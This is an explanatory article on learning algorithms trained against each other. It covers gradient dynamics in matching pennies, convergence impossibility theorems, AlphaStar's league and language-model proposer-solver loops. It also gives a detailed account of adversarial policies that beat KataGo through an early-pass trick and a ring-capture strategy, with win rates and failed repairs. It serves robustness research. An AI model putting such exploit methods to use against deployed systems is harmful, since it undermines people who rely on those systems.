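# Learning algorithms that train against one another: how they behave, what their designers decide, and who is responsible

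## What changes when a learner's environment contains another learner

Some computer programs change their behaviour in response to the results of their past actions. A backgammon program can adjust its play slightly after each win or loss, and a program that sets hotel prices can adjust them after each day's bookings. Such a program is a *learner*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action based on what it observes, and its *reward* is the number, defined by whoever built the program, that its learning method is designed to increase. The best-understood results in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies these programs, concern a single learner in an environment that does not itself learn.

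Many learners now train or operate alongside other learners. Go programs train against copies of themselves, and shops let their pricing software react to other shops' pricing software. Each learner is then part of the other's environment. One plausible view is that this kind of interaction occurs only when somebody deliberately engineers it, so responsibility for the results rests with the *designers* (whoever chose the learners' objectives, methods, settings and training partners) and the *deployers* (whoever put the learners to work where they affect others). The word "engineered" combines several claims, which are hard to separate without first seeing how two learners affect each other.

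### Matching pennies

Two players each lay down a coin, heads or tails up. If the coins match, the first player, Matcher, wins 1 from the second, Mismatcher. If they differ, Matcher loses 1 to Mismatcher. Game theorists say "players" and "payoffs" where AI researchers say "learners" and "rewards", and the terms are interchangeable here. In this game a policy is a single number, the probability of showing heads.

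A player's *best response* is the policy that earns it the most, given what the others do. If Mismatcher shows heads 60 per cent of the time, Matcher's best response is to always show heads, for an average gain of 0.2 a round. Mismatcher's best response to that is to always show tails. Matcher should then always show tails too, and the cycle continues. It stops only when both players show heads half the time. That pair of policies is the game's *Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which each is a best response to the rest. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, if players may randomise.

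At the equilibrium, Mismatcher plays each option half the time, so Matcher earns zero on average whatever it does. Matcher therefore has no incentive to keep playing half and half or to change.

Let *x* be Matcher's probability of heads minus ½, and *y* the same for Mismatcher. The coins match with probability ½ + 2*xy* and differ with probability ½ − 2*xy*, so Matcher's expected payoff is 4*xy* and Mismatcher's is −4*xy*. The equilibrium is at *x* = *y* = 0.

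### A guarantee that lapses

Suppose first that Mismatcher never changes and shows heads 60 per cent of the time, so *y* = 0.1. Matcher learns by gradient ascent, which means it moves its policy a small step each round in the direction that raises its payoff. The payoff rises at a rate of 4*y* = 0.4 as *x* grows, so with a step size of 0.025, Matcher adds 0.01 to *x* each round. Starting from *x* = 0, it reaches *x* = ½ after 50 rounds. It then shows heads every time, which is the best response, and stays there. A smaller step would take longer and end in the same place.

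More elaborate methods have similar guarantees. Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, describe UCB1, a method for a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. It scores each machine by its average payout so far plus a bonus that is larger for machines it has seldom tried, then plays the one with the highest score. Its total shortfall against always playing the best machine grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays. The proof assumes that each machine's odds stay fixed, but a second learner is in effect a machine whose odds change in response to how the gambler plays it.

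When a learner's environment contains another learner, the environment changes as the other learner does, a condition called *non-stationarity*. Most guarantees for single learners assume that the next situation and reward depend in a fixed way on the present situation and the learner's own action. Once another program is adjusting its policy, that relationship changes, and each program may go on adapting to the other without end. This happens even when the two share a goal, because each still changes what the other needs to learn. Many learners also store old experiences and train on them again later. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2019) points out that those experiences may record an outdated version of the other learner.

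Designers have several ways to handle another learner's changing behavior. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort them by sophistication, from methods that ignore the other learner, through methods that discard old data or prepare for particular types of opponent, to methods that model the opponent, or even the opponent's model of them. A popular alternative is to change the training by using a critic, a component that estimates how good each action is. The critic receives every learner's observations and actions, so it can take any change of policy into account. After training, the designer removes the critic and each learner acts alone. This method requires access to all the learners, so a team can use it to train its own programs, but a firm can't use it against a rival's program.

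### Outward, round and inward

Now let both players learn, each following its own gradient with the effective step of 0.1, and assume that each can see the other's current probability. If they update at the same moment, the new values are

*x*′ = *x* + 0.1*y* and *y*′ = *y* − 0.1*x*.

Squaring both equations and adding them cancels the cross terms, leaving *x*′² + *y*′² = 1.01(*x*² + *y*²). The distance from equilibrium therefore grows by a factor of √1.01, or about half a per cent, at every step, wherever the players start. After 100 steps, a distance of 0.10 has become about 0.16. It exceeds one half shortly after the 320th step, and soon after that one player's probability reaches 0 or 1.

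Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) explain this outward drift geometrically in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*. In the limit of infinitely small steps, the players would circle the equilibrium forever. A real step follows a short straight line tangent to the circle, so it ends slightly outside. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't reverse it. With an effective step of 0.01, the players need 1,000 updates to go as far round, and by then their distance from the equilibrium has grown from 0.10 to 0.105.

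Suppose instead that the players take turns. Matcher moves first, and Mismatcher reacts to Matcher's *new* policy, so that *y*′ = *y* − 0.1*x*′. The quantity *x*² + *y*² + 0.1*xy* now stays exactly constant, so play stays on a slightly squashed circle. Bailey and colleagues proved the general version of this result for two-player zero-sum games (where one side's gain is the other's loss) when policies can be any number and the steps are not too large.

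A third arrangement, the extragradient method, moves the players toward the equilibrium. Both first compute where a simultaneous step would take them, then return to where they were and take their actual step using the gradients from that look-ahead point. In matching pennies, each step multiplies their distance from the equilibrium by √0.9901.

| Order of updates | Distance from equilibrium after 100 steps, starting at *x* = 0.10, *y* = 0 |
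|---|---|
| Both at once | 0.164 |
| In turn | between 0.098 and 0.103 |
| Both at once, with look-ahead | 0.061 |

The game, the objectives, the step size and the starting point are the same in all three rows. The choice of learning rule can matter in games other than matching pennies too. In *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025) compared three learning rules that become identical as the step size approaches zero. They found that at finite step sizes the rules can behave drastically differently, even in simple games with two actions per player.

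Averaging over time is another way to get an equilibrium out of the spiral. Over those 100 simultaneous steps, the mean of *x* is about −0.008 and the mean of *y* about −0.024. The average pair of policies is roughly 0.026 from equilibrium, while the actual pair ends at 0.164, because the players' swings from one side to the other mostly cancel in the average. Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, proved a similar result for payoffs. In any two-player, two-action game, gradient learners with vanishingly small steps either settle at a Nash equilibrium or receive average payoffs that match those of some Nash equilibrium. The same holds when the steps are finite and shrink over time. *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2019) covers fixed-size steps in games with two strategies per player. The policies move away from the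 equilibrium, but each player's average shortfall against its best single action still goes to zero.

Papers on learning in games often call this convergence, which can mislead because the term describes the record of play rather than the current policies. Someone who stops training at step 100 and deploys the current policies gets the pair at 0.164.

The best-known working system with this problem is the *generative adversarial network*, or GAN, a method for producing synthetic images and other data. It trains two neural networks against each other. The generator produces fakes, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real examples. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) reduces the method to one adjustable number per network and finds the same behavior as in the pennies game. Simultaneous updates move away from the equilibrium at every step, for every starting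 point and every learning rate. In experiments, alternating updates circled the equilibrium with no sign of settling. Engineers commonly train the two networks in turn anyway, because this saves storing a copy of the earlier parameters. Several of the inward-bending methods, including extragradient variants, were developed in work on this problem.

### What no learning rule can do

A look-ahead step fixes matching pennies, but two theorems limit the prospects for a rule that fixes every game. The theorems hold under conditions that are easy to leave out when summarizing the results.

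*Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) studies *uncoupled* learning rules, in which each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current policies and on that player's own payoffs, but not on anyone else's payoffs. Most learners are in this position, because a rival's behaviour is far easier to observe than its payoffs. The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that run in continuous time and use current policies but not past ones. To succeed, a rule must reach the equilibrium from every starting point, and small disturbances around the equilibrium must die away exponentially. Hart and Mas-Colell give examples of games with a single equilibrium where no such rule succeeds both in the game itself and in every game with slightly different payoffs.

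One of their examples is a three-player version of matching pennies. Player 1 gains by differing from player 2, player 2 by differing from player 3, and player 3 by differing from player 1. At equilibrium all three show heads half the time. If player 3's payoffs change slightly, player 1's policy must change to keep player 3 indifferent between heads and tails. The new equilibrium therefore has player 1 showing heads with probability 0.51, say, while the other two stay at one half, and a successful rule must let player 1 rest there. But player 1's own payoffs have not changed, and an uncoupled rule cannot react to player 3's. So player 1 must also rest at 0.51 in the original game whenever the others are at one half, and the same argument applies to 0.49 or 0.52. This means nothing moves player 1 back to one half when it alone has deviated, and the same is true of the other two players. The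 diagonal entries of the matrix that describes how small disturbances evolve are then all zero, so its eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot all have the negative real parts that stability requires.

Despite the theorem, uncoupled rules do reach equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. A player in these games who knows its own payoffs also knows the other's, so matching pennies is not a counterexample to the theorem. Uncoupled rules also reach *correlated equilibria*, a looser kind of equilibrium in which players' actions can depend on a shared signal. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, showed that players who experiment at random and recall the last two periods can find an equilibrium without randomised policies wherever one exists. With less memory, the guarantee fails for some games, though perhaps not for many. According to *Game Connectivity and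 Adaptive Dynamics* (2023), when there are enough players relative to the number of actions, a simple rule finds such an equilibrium in all but an exponentially small fraction of the games that have one.

A learning rule's memory can also take the form of extra internal quantities, such as a forecast of where payoffs are heading. Toonsi and Shamma (2025), in *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, proved that for any finite game with an isolated equilibrium in which every player mixes all its actions, some uncoupled rule with internal state converges from nearby starting points. They also constructed pairs of games such that any rule of this type that learns the equilibrium of one game can never learn that of the other. So a designer can fit a rule to a game, but has to know something about the game to do it. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations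 of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong, 2026) also surveys the classical field and traces its obstacles to the same source, a player's ignorance of its opponents' objectives.

*An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou, Piliouras and Spendlove, 2023) proves that, for some two-player game with three actions each, no learning rule of a certain kind converges to the Nash equilibria. The theorem does not require the rules to be uncoupled, so the result holds even if the players know everything about each other's payoffs. It covers rules in continuous or discrete time that are deterministic and continuous and depend only on the current policies. Every Nash equilibrium must be a resting point. Convergence means that some continuous measure of "height" falls strictly along every path outside the equilibria and is constant on each connected group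 of them.

No convergent rule exists for that game because its equilibria form a closed loop, while the space of all policy pairs is a solid block without holes. Such a rule would have to move the whole block continuously into a thin tube around the loop while leaving each point of the loop in place. This is impossible, much as one cannot slide a drumhead onto its rim without tearing it.

The requirement about height makes the test stricter than convergence alone. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *Nash-convergence of Game Dynamics and Complexity*, note that some rules for this game lead play from every starting point to an equilibrium. Such rules fail the stricter test because play can start beside one part of the loop, travel right across the block, and come to rest on another part.

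The game is also *degenerate*. Its loop depends on exact coincidences among the payoffs, and almost any small change to them destroys it. Hart and Mas-Colell's result, by contrast, survives such changes. Convergent rules do exist for nondegenerate games. Milionis and colleagues give one that picks an equilibrium and moves straight toward it, with a speed that falls to zero at any equilibrium on the way. But someone must first find the equilibrium, which computer scientists believe is intractable in general. Biggar and colleagues examined three families of convergent rules and showed that if any of them could be computed quickly, classes of computational problems that most experts think are different would be the same. They conjecture that this holds for all convergent rules. In nondegenerate games, then, the obstacle seems to be computation rather than shape.

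The problem remains even if approximate equilibria are enough. Milionis and colleagues describe a family of games, this time not limited to coincidences, in which no rule converges to the approximate equilibria if every approximate equilibrium must be a resting point. An earlier version of the paper, *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), gives this result for tolerances up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1. The theorem does not apply to random rules. Even a rule that jumps blindly around the policy space will eventually land near an equilibrium, though this takes exponentially long. For rules with memory, the impossibility result holds only under further assumptions.

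Zero-sum games avoid the obstacle in the first theorem, but learning can still fail in them when payoffs are not concave. Payoffs are seldom concave in neural network training, so researchers usually aim for a weaker target, a point where, to a first approximation, no player can gain by changing its policy slightly. In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026) built a zero-sum game with quadratic payoffs and only three numbers per player in which these points form a six-edged loop plus one isolated point. In this game, no continuous, deterministic learning rule that stays still at all of these points can reliably reach the set from every starting point. The result covers simultaneous gradient steps, extragradient and momentum methods, but not rules that use randomness or aim for one selected point.

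The theorems rule out a universal learning rule that a designer could use without knowing the game and rely on to find equilibrium, whatever the other learners are rewarded for. They don't show that learning usually fails. Even at equilibrium, where no learner has an incentive to change its strategy alone, the result may be bad for the players or for others.

### Who engineered the spiral?

The two matching pennies learners that move steadily away from equilibrium have an interaction that is engineered in two senses: someone *made the learners meet* by writing the script that pairs them, and someone *set the terms on which they learn* by choosing the payoffs, the gradient method, the step size, and the order of updates. But probably no one *intended the outcome*. A programmer who hoped for equilibrium but happened to update both players at once would get the same spiral. Much GAN training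 has gone the same way, with the networks circling even though one team controlled everything.

The senses separate further when the learners have different owners. Suppose two firms each run one of the pennies learners, and neither firm chose the other as an opponent. If both programs happen to update at midnight, play spirals outward. If one updates at midnight and the other at noon, they take turns, and play circles. The order of updates is one of the terms of learning and determines the outcome, but neither firm set it. It results from the two firms' schedules, which each firm drew up for its own reasons.

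Either firm could still change this outcome on its own, even if it never chose it. When the firms update simultaneously with different effective steps *s* and *t*, the distance, weighted to allow for the difference in steps, grows by a factor of √(1 + *st*) each round. By cutting its own step to a tenth of its size, either firm could reduce the growth over 100 rounds from 64 per cent to 5 per cent.

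"Responsible" also needs careful definition. A person is *causally* responsible for an outcome if their action or inaction helped cause it. A person is *morally* responsible if others can fairly blame or praise them for it, which ordinarily requires some control over what happened and some means of foreseeing it. A person is *legally* responsible if the law attaches a consequence, such as damages or a fine, and legal standards may be stricter or looser than moral ones. Both midnight firms are causally responsible for the spiral. Whether either is to blame depends on whether it knew, or should have found out, that the other firm's program was learning too.

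## Game-playing programs: from one opponent to a managed population

Teams that train game-playing programs are well placed to engineer the interaction between learners because they usually own every learner involved. They can pick the opponents, rewrite the learning rule and stop whenever they like, which neither of the two pennies firms could do. Their usual method is *self-play*, in which a learner's opponents are copies or earlier versions of itself. Self-play is one form of *co-training*, which is training two or more learners together so that each is part of the other's environment.

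### One program on both sides of the board

Gerald Tesauro at IBM built TD-Gammon, a backgammon program, in the early 1990s. Its neural network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. On each turn the program rolls the dice, scores the position that each legal move would lead to, and plays the best move for whichever side is to move. Suppose White's estimated chance was 0.60 before a turn and 0.70 after it. The later estimate is probably more accurate because it is one step closer to the end of the game, so the program adjusts the network to move its earlier estimate slightly towards 0.70. When the game ends, the program uses the actual result in place of the later estimate. After about 1.5 million games, the network, which had started with random settings, played almost as well as the best humans.

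The dice helped by leading games into positions that neither side would have chosen. This provided some of the *exploration* a learner needs (trying actions that do not currently look best in order to learn about them).

Go and chess have no dice to vary the games, so AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, adds random noise. It gets much of its improvement from search. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes how KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns in a similar way. KataGo's network has two main outputs: a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. The program plays both sides. Before each move, it uses both outputs to guide a search through many continuations, and it usually finds a better move than the network alone would have picked. Training then adjusts the move probabilities to match what the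 search chose and the estimate to match who won. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

This works partly because the opponent is always about as strong as the learner. A beginner who played only grandmasters would lose every game whatever they tried, and learn little. The other reason is the structure of the game. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning*, call a game *transitive* if, whenever policy A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. In such a game, a version that beats its predecessor also beats everything its predecessor could beat, so each new opponent is stronger than the last.

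### Rock, paper, scissors

The moves in rock-paper-scissors can't be ranked from worst to best, because each beats one move and loses to another. A learner that starts with rock and trains only against its latest version will switch to paper, then scissors, then back to rock. Each switch is the best response to the previous version and wins every game against it, so a designer who watched only those results would think the learner was steadily improving.

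In *fictitious play*, which the mathematician George Brown proposed in 1951, the learner plays its best response in each round to the average of all past play, rather than to the latest opponent. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the cycle spends a third of its time on each sign, which happens to be the equilibrium mixture, so this game hides the problem with cycling. Suppose instead that rock's win over scissors pays 2 and the other wins pay 1. The Nash equilibrium is then to play rock a quarter of the time, paper half the time and scissors a quarter.

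If the record starts with one rock, the best answer is paper until the record holds one rock and three papers, when paper and scissors tie. If the learner switches at every tie, it then plays scissors twice, rock twice, paper four times, and so on in blocks of eight.

| 400 rounds of training | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Most an opponent can gain per round against this mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
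| Against the latest version only | 134 | 133 | 133 | 0.33 |
| Against the average of all past play | 101 | 199 | 100 | 0.0025 |
| Nash equilibrium | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0 |

As in matching pennies, only the record of past play approaches equilibrium, so a designer who wants the equilibrium has to deploy the mixture of past choices, not just the learner's latest one. This convergence holds for two-player zero-sum games, but DiGiovanni and Zell (2021) note in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* that even the record may fail to settle when the payoffs do not sum to zero.

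Computing time is also a problem. Finding a best response to a record of past moves takes one line of arithmetic in rock-paper-scissors, but it can take days of computing in a complex video game, and much of that time goes to opponents that the learner already beats.

### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. Players choose one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, each with different units. Many strategies form cycles, in which one beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. DeepMind's program, AlphaStar, is the best-documented attempt to manage such cycles by choosing which versions of a program train against each other. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019)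 describes it.

AlphaStar began by imitating people. The team trained a network to predict human moves in 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top fifth, then refined it on 16,000 games that very strong players had won. They started this way because good strategies are hard to find by exploration. A program that has learned to fight with ground units will do worse if it clumsily tries aircraft, and random variation will almost never produce the thousands of correct steps that make aircraft worthwhile. Human games also influenced the reinforcement learning that followed. The program received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but it was also penalized for straying from the imitation policy and sometimes received extra reward for following a build order from a human game.

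The team then set up a *league* of twelve learners. As they trained, the system regularly saved frozen copies of them, which stayed in the league as opponents. After 44 days it held almost 900 players. The learners had three roles:

- **Main agents**, one for each race, were the programs that the team wanted to deploy. They spent 35 per cent of their games on self-play, 50 per cent on frozen players from the whole league, and 15 per cent on past exploiters and old main agents that they could no longer beat.
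- **Main exploiters**, also one for each race, trained to beat the current main agents. Once an exploiter won more than 70 per cent of its games against all three, or ran out of time, the system froze a copy and reset the exploiter to the imitation policy so that it would look for a new weakness.
- **League exploiters**, two for each race, looked for strategies that beat everyone in the league. After each frozen copy they had a one-in-four chance of a reset.

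Exploiters did not need to be good all-round players, because even a strategy that won only by surprise was useful if the main agents then learned to stop it.

The designers used a weighted random draw to choose which frozen opponents a main agent played. If the agent beats an opponent with probability *x*, that opponent's weight is (1 − *x*)^*p*, where the designer picks the exponent *p*. Take three opponents that the agent beats 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time. With *p* = 2 their weights are 0.01, 0.25 and 0.81, so the agent plays the hardest one in about 76 per cent of these games and the easiest in about 1 per cent. An opponent that always loses has zero weight and is never drawn. A learner that loses to nearly everyone gains little from this weighting, so for main exploiters and struggling main agents Vinyals and colleagues used *x*(1 − *x*), which is highest for evenly matched opponents.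 With the same three opponents, the agent would play the middle one 58 per cent of the time.

On Battle.net, the game's public online ladder, the final agents reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races and placed above 99.8 per cent of ranked players. AlphaStar played under limits on its speed and view of the map. It also played from anonymous accounts, so the test did not measure how well a person could exploit it after repeated games, as Vinyals and colleagues point out.

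The team also ran smaller experiments, with one map and only Protoss players, to find out what each part contributed. They measured strength with Elo ratings, in which a player that never acts scores 0. They measured forgetting by the learner's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions.

| Opponents during training | Rating | Win rate against most troublesome past version |
|---|---|---|
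| Latest version only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally (fictitious play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, harder ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half latest version, half harder past versions | 1,540 | 71% |
| The same, plus main exploiters | 1,693 | not given |
| The same, plus both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | not given |

Pure self-play produced a strong program, but on average over training it lost more often than it won against some earlier version of itself. Fictitious play fixed most of this forgetting, but the program was far weaker after the same amount of training. Mixing the two methods kept the benefits of both. Removing both kinds of exploiter from the full league lowered the program's rating by 284 points. By the paper's formula, a player with that advantage wins about three games in four.

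Removing the human games lowered the rating far more, to 149, which is below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. A program trained only to imitate human games, with no reinforcement learning, reached 936. Much of what the league achieved therefore depended on its members having first learned from human games.

Cycles persisted in the league, where Vinyals and colleagues counted around 3 million rock-paper-scissors cycles involving at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The exploiters kept cycling, while the main agents, which had to counter all of them, mostly improved. A later paper, *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, kept the league and gave exploiters specific goals, which made them much better at finding weaknesses.

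### Partners that fit only each other

Learners that train together can also come to depend on each other's behavior. Marc Lanctot and colleagues, in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), called this *joint policy correlation* and proposed a way to measure it. Their method trains a pair of learners from scratch five times, changing only the random numbers. Player 1 from each run then plays with player 2 from each run, and the rewards go into a five-by-five table. The diagonal shows the rewards for pairs that trained together, and the other twenty entries show the rewards for learners from different runs.

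If the learners have learned the game, pairs from different runs should do about as well as pairs trained together. If *D* is the average on the diagonal and *O* the average elsewhere, the proportional loss is (*D* − *O*)/*D*. For example, with averages of 30 and 20, a policy loses a third of its reward when paired with a partner from a different run of the same training. In the laser-tag games that Lanctot and colleagues used as examples, pairs from the same run coordinated, while pairs from different runs got in each other's way. The method extends to more players, but the table grows quickly, with five runs of a four-player game giving 625 combinations.

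A more recent experiment shows how narrow such a habit can be. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) tested a policy from self-play in a small grid game in which the players could not see each other's positions. The policy scored 240 when paired with a copy of itself, but only 4.6 with a partner that the researchers had trained to find its weaknesses without simply sabotaging the game. The policy had come to rely on both players moving around each other clockwise. The rules don't favour that direction, but its partner in self-play always moved the same way, so relying on it never lowered its score during training.

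Lanctot and colleagues proposed a remedy that resembles AlphaStar's league. It builds a population of policies and trains each new one against a mixture of the existing ones, so a habit that suits only one partner is no longer an advantage.

### How a weak player beats KataGo

Go seemed safer than StarCraft or laser tag. Some researchers had argued that real games become more transitive as players get better, so cycles should matter little among the strongest players. KataGo was much stronger than the best humans, and its opponent in training was rewarded for exploiting its mistakes.

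Wang and colleagues tested this by training a program solely to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo and had their adversary play against it repeatedly, learning only from the adversary's own moves. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Because KataGo did not change during training, the adversary faced an ordinary single-learner problem.

Their first adversary won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules used. The team blocked this with a hand-written rule about passing, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 test games. So they trained a second adversary, which lets KataGo form a large ring of stones, surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99 per cent for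 most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

The usual way to make a Go program stronger is to give it more search, measured in *visits*, each of which is one step of look-ahead. At 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than any human, but the adversary beat it in 97 per cent of 1,000 games. When KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games. Yet amateurs beat the adversary and lose to KataGo, so the three form a rock-paper-scissors cycle even though KataGo plays at a superhuman level.

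The adversary also won a few games against two other Go programs that it had never trained on, so the weakness extends beyond one program. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the trick from the game records and used it without computer help to win over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The researcher also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Wang and colleagues cite a separate attack that won 90 per cent of games against a copy of AlphaZero playing without search, and 65 per cent when the copy used 800 visits.

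### Three attempts at repair

Within weeks, KataGo's developer, David Wu, began starting a small share of self-play games from hand-written positions in which the ring attack was already under way. The share was 0.08 per cent at first, in December 2022. This worked against the existing adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired networks, it again won almost half its games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

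Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two alternatives. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training a new adversary against the updated KataGo. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that the local patches might be the cause of the weakness.

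| Program under attack | Visits per move | Win rate of the newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, with ring positions in training | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same repair with more training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, same repair with more positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
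| Transformer-based program | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows differ in the amount of search and in how much computing the attacker used, so they don't rank the repairs exactly. But they show that every defended program often lost to an opponent that a club player could beat. The repairs still helped somewhat, since one new adversary won 81 per cent of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits but only 4 per cent at 4,096, whereas the original attack had carried over easily to deeper search.

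All of the attacks in the table use rings. A person who has learned to defend against one variation can handle the rest, but each repair worked mainly against the variations in its training data. Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, an account of these experiments, was wary of reading much into which ring a given adversary ends up using. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack without a ring, in which KataGo repeatedly gives away two stones for nothing. This attack beat the December 2023 network in 91 per cent of games at 512 visits, but was less effective against deeper search.

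The transformer result rules out convolutional networks as the sole cause. The cause could still be self-play training or deep learning in general, and the experiments can't distinguish between them. Self-play is a plausible cause because an opponent that misjudges rings in the same way as the learner will not target them, so training does not penalize the mistake. Testing this properly would require training a Go program of similar strength with a league or another population method. Tseng and colleagues recommend trying such methods but did not do so.

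On 29 July 2026 the KataGo project released its first official version to support transformers and announced that its main training run would switch to them. The newest official network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, and nobody appears to have published a test of the ring attack on the new networks. The results from Tseng and colleagues' own transformer give little reason to expect that the switch alone will help.

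Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, also beat KataGo that month, by two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. KataGo had given Shin a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and had 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game, Shin planned to choose an opening that left less open board on which to lose that lead. He won the match through strong ordinary play with a handicap, so this defeat differs from the others and provides little evidence about the blind spot.

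### What the designers decided

Behind each of these programs is a set of decisions that somebody had to make before or during training.

| Decision | KataGo | AlphaStar |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | The current network, on both sides | Current main agents, frozen past players and exploiters |
| Reward | The result of the game | The result, plus rewards for following human build orders and a penalty for straying from human play |
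| Starting point | Random play; later, some games from hand-written positions | Imitation of human games |
| When to freeze a copy | At intervals, for release to users | At intervals, or when an exploiter wins more than 70% of its games |
| When to stop | Still training in 2026 | After 44 days |

In the terms of the pennies example, the designers made the learners meet and set the terms on which they learned. They also intended the general outcome, a program that wins, but they did not choose the particular policies, some of which surprised them. Tesauro did not specify TD-Gammon's opening moves, and some that it learned were moves experts had undervalued and later adopted. KataGo came to misjudge rings, although nobody decided that it should. The AlphaStar team found that letting the program act faster than their limit made it weaker, possibly because it spent its training perfecting small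 manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies.

Because Wu had full control over training, he could respond to that last result, though apparently not remove it. How much effort to put into this was also a design decision. Wu kept the share of ring positions to a few tenths of a per cent, which protected KataGo's strength in normal games. Tseng and colleagues cared more about robustness and were willing to give up some of that strength, so they devoted 18 per cent of games to the adversary in their nine-round experiment. Even then, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, and the last attacker still succeeded.

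## Language models that set and solve each other's problems

In Go, the rules determine which positions are legal and who has won, so two copies of a program can train each other without outside help. No such rules exist for most of what language models, programs that learn to produce text, do. Developers usually improve a model's reasoning by reinforcement learning on large collections of problems with known answers, which people have to write or gather. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to do without these collections by having one learner, the *proposer*, write problems for another, the *solver*, to attempt. This resembles self-play, but the two sides do different jobs, and somebody still has to decide what counts as a proper problem and a correct answer.

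### One round of the loop

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use a single network that acts as proposer or solver depending on the prompt. Each problem concerns a short program in the language Python, and a round has four steps:

1. The proposer receives a few earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. It writes a program and an input, say a program that adds up the even numbers in a list, and the list 3, 4, 8.
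2. Python runs the program. If the program crashes, the system discards the problem. Otherwise the output, 12, becomes the correct answer.
3. The solver sees the program and the list and tries several times to predict the output. Python compares each prediction with 12.
4. The learning method adjusts the network for both jobs. A correct prediction earns the solver a reward of 1, and the proposer's reward depends on how often the solver succeeded.

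In other rounds the solver has to find an input that gives a known output, or write the program from examples of what it does.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) applied the loop to mathematics problems written in ordinary language, which Python cannot check. Its proposer and solver start as copies of the same model and train separately, each staying frozen while the other learns. The solver answers each problem several times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If six of ten attempts give 12, three give 15 and one gives 9, the solver learns to answer 12, even if 12 is wrong.

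### Why difficulty matters

Many of these systems, including R-Zero, use a learning method called group relative policy optimisation, which compares each attempt at a problem with the others in a group of attempts at it. If an attempt earns reward *r*, and the group's rewards have mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the method adjusts the model in proportion to (*r* − *m*)/*s*. This makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

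If the solver makes eight attempts and all are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the average and there is nothing to reinforce. The table also gives the proposer's reward in Absolute Zero. This reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, except that it is 0 when the solver always or never succeeds.

| Right answers out of 8 | Adjustment for each right answer | Adjustment for each wrong answer | Proposer's reward |
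|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.875 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.5 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.125 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 |

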